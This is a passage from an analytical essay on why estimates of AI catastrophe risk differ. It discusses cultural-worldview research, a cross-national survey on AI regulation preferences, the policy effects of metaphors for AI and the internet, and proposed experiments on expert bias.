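Kahan answered the complaint about small percentages of explained variation, though he was replying to economists who had criticised his work on gun control. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Kahan and Braman (2003) imagine a drug that raises the survival rate for a disease from 36% to 64%. Taking the drug accounts for only 8% of the variation in who survives, but no doctor would call it unimportant. Small differences of opinion can also add up to large political effects when millions of people vote.

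This is a good reason to study worldviews in politics, but it helps less with p(doom), where the question is why individual estimates differ so much. A cause that accounts for 5% of the variation may matter in an election, but it leaves the other 95% unexplained.

Sjöberg mentions one large exception. Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter studied American elites, from military leaders to liberal media figures, and found that two measures of political ideology explained more than 40% of the variation in the perceived risk of nuclear power. Sjöberg suspected that these groups disagreed more than the general public does, and that the study's questions about risk overlapped with its questions about politics. These elites resemble the people in the AI dispute more than church members in Fresno do, but the 40% figure excludes nuclear scientists, the group most like AI researchers.

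### Left, right and AI regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no sign that political ideology predicts what people want governments to do about AI, as it should if AI divided the public the way climate change does. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

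People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Left-right ideology did not shape these choices or predict general support for regulating AI.

Outlook could still matter indirectly, by influencing how risky AI seems. The analysis of general support would miss this because it compared left and right after accounting for perceived risk. The choices between proposals are better evidence because the researchers compared people on the left and right directly. However, a left-right scale doesn't measure group and grid. A libertarian and a religious traditionalist may both call themselves right-wing but disagree about authority. "Left" and "right" may also mean different things in China and Brazil, so combining countries could hide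 differences within each one.

The survey also measured views on policy, not estimates of the probability of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can still want strict safety rules because of scams, accidents or job losses.

### When the internet was a place

Early debates about nanotechnology often compared it with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, according to *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI. Maas also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on three early names for the internet. A "World Wide Web" sounds like something that grew by itself and that nobody can regulate. An "Information Superhighway" sounds like national infrastructure that a government pays for and controls. "Cyberspace" could suggest either a lawless frontier or territory with owners and a state in charge.

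For over a decade, the US military treated cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas credits this framing with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. That is plausible, because soldiers defend territory, while engineers usually maintain communications networks. But a military that wanted a larger role would also have had reason to prefer this framing. To separate the two explanations, a historian could look for a country that faced similar attacks, described the internet differently and left cybersecurity to civilians.

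Court cases show the role of metaphor more clearly, because judges have to explain their decisions. In the mid-2000s, US courts tended to compare search engines to newspaper editorials when deciding cases about censorship. American law strongly protects an editor's choice of what to print, so the comparison helped companies defend their choice of search results. Similarly, if a chatbot is like a search engine, a US law that shields websites from liability for other people's content may protect its owner. If it is more like an author, the owner may be liable for its false statements. But a judge may choose the outcome first and the analogy afterwards.

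An older example of the tool framing comes from the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, campaigns there against American ideas attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" instead of "thinking machines". Researchers turned to managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the term "AI" until 1987. By then the US defence research agency DARPA was four years into a ten-year, $1 billion programme to build machines that think.

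This is unusually good evidence that a framing can determine what researchers study. But the Soviet state punished people for holding the wrong view, so a metaphor researchers are free to ignore should have a weaker effect.

### What each comparison for AI would favour

Maas lists 55 ways of describing AI and the policy issues that each brings to mind. The table gives some examples, the last of which is a metaphor for data rather than for AI itself.

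| Comparison | What it puts on the agenda |
|---|---|
| Weapon | The laws of war, the spread of dangerous systems, terrorism |
| Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states and the balance of power |
| Organism | Studying AI's behaviour as biologists study animals |
| Tool | Reliability and good engineering |
| Product | Product safety rules and purchasing standards |
| Electricity | Use throughout the economy, effects on inequality |
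| Public utility (for data) | Public investment and institutions to look after shared data |

These links are reasonable suggestions about where a comparison might lead, but Maas doesn't test them. The review cites only one experiment to show that a metaphor changes policy choices, the one about crime as a beast or a virus, and its effect shrank in later studies. The European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA, 2021) likewise asserted that describing AI as doing things "like humans" shapes developers' priorities.

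The same comparison can also support opposite policies. A government that sees AI as a weapon might negotiate a treaty to ban it, or might hurry to build it before its rivals do. In the 2022 tournament, one team similarly used the species comparison to argue that human extinction was unlikely.

A metaphor could also change policy without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. If officials classify AI as a product, they can use the safety standards and inspectors that existing law provides, whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%. Evidence that a metaphor changed law or policy is therefore weak evidence that it changed estimates of p(doom).

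### From the public to specialists

Most participants in the older studies were members of the public, and many had barely thought about the technology. AI researchers know more, but their outlook may still influence them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, found that Americans who were better at science and mathematics were more culturally divided over climate change. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, claim that cultural worldviews pervade experts' assessments as well. Still, someone who has published papers on AI safety is unlikely to respond to two balanced paragraphs as people did when they first heard of nanotechnology.

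The older disputes also involved harms that people could count, such as gun deaths or illnesses from pollution. Counting didn't end those disputes, but it let people discover that they had badly overestimated or underestimated a danger. People can't check estimates of extinction risk from AI this way, because AI has never caused an extinction. Outlook could therefore influence estimates of AI risk more than it influenced estimates of more familiar dangers.

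Disagreement over AI risk may reflect a different kind of outlook from the one Douglas and Wildavsky described. They would expect people who admire business to dismiss warnings about its products, but Dario Amodei, who runs one of the largest AI companies, has given a 25% chance that things will go very badly with AI. He is only one case, which can't refute a theory about averages, and his job doesn't reveal his views on equality or authority. Still, the skeptics and the concerned in the 2023 project argued about precedents, the speed of change and long chains of reasoning, and much less about how society should be organised.

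Researchers could adapt the nanotechnology experiment to test whether those habits of thought matter. They would give AI experts balanced information about a danger outside their field that few of them had considered, then ask them to estimate the probability of a precisely defined disaster. If experts with high and low estimates of AI risk also diverged on the new subject, they would probably be drawing on a broader outlook, since neither group would have an earlier position to defend.
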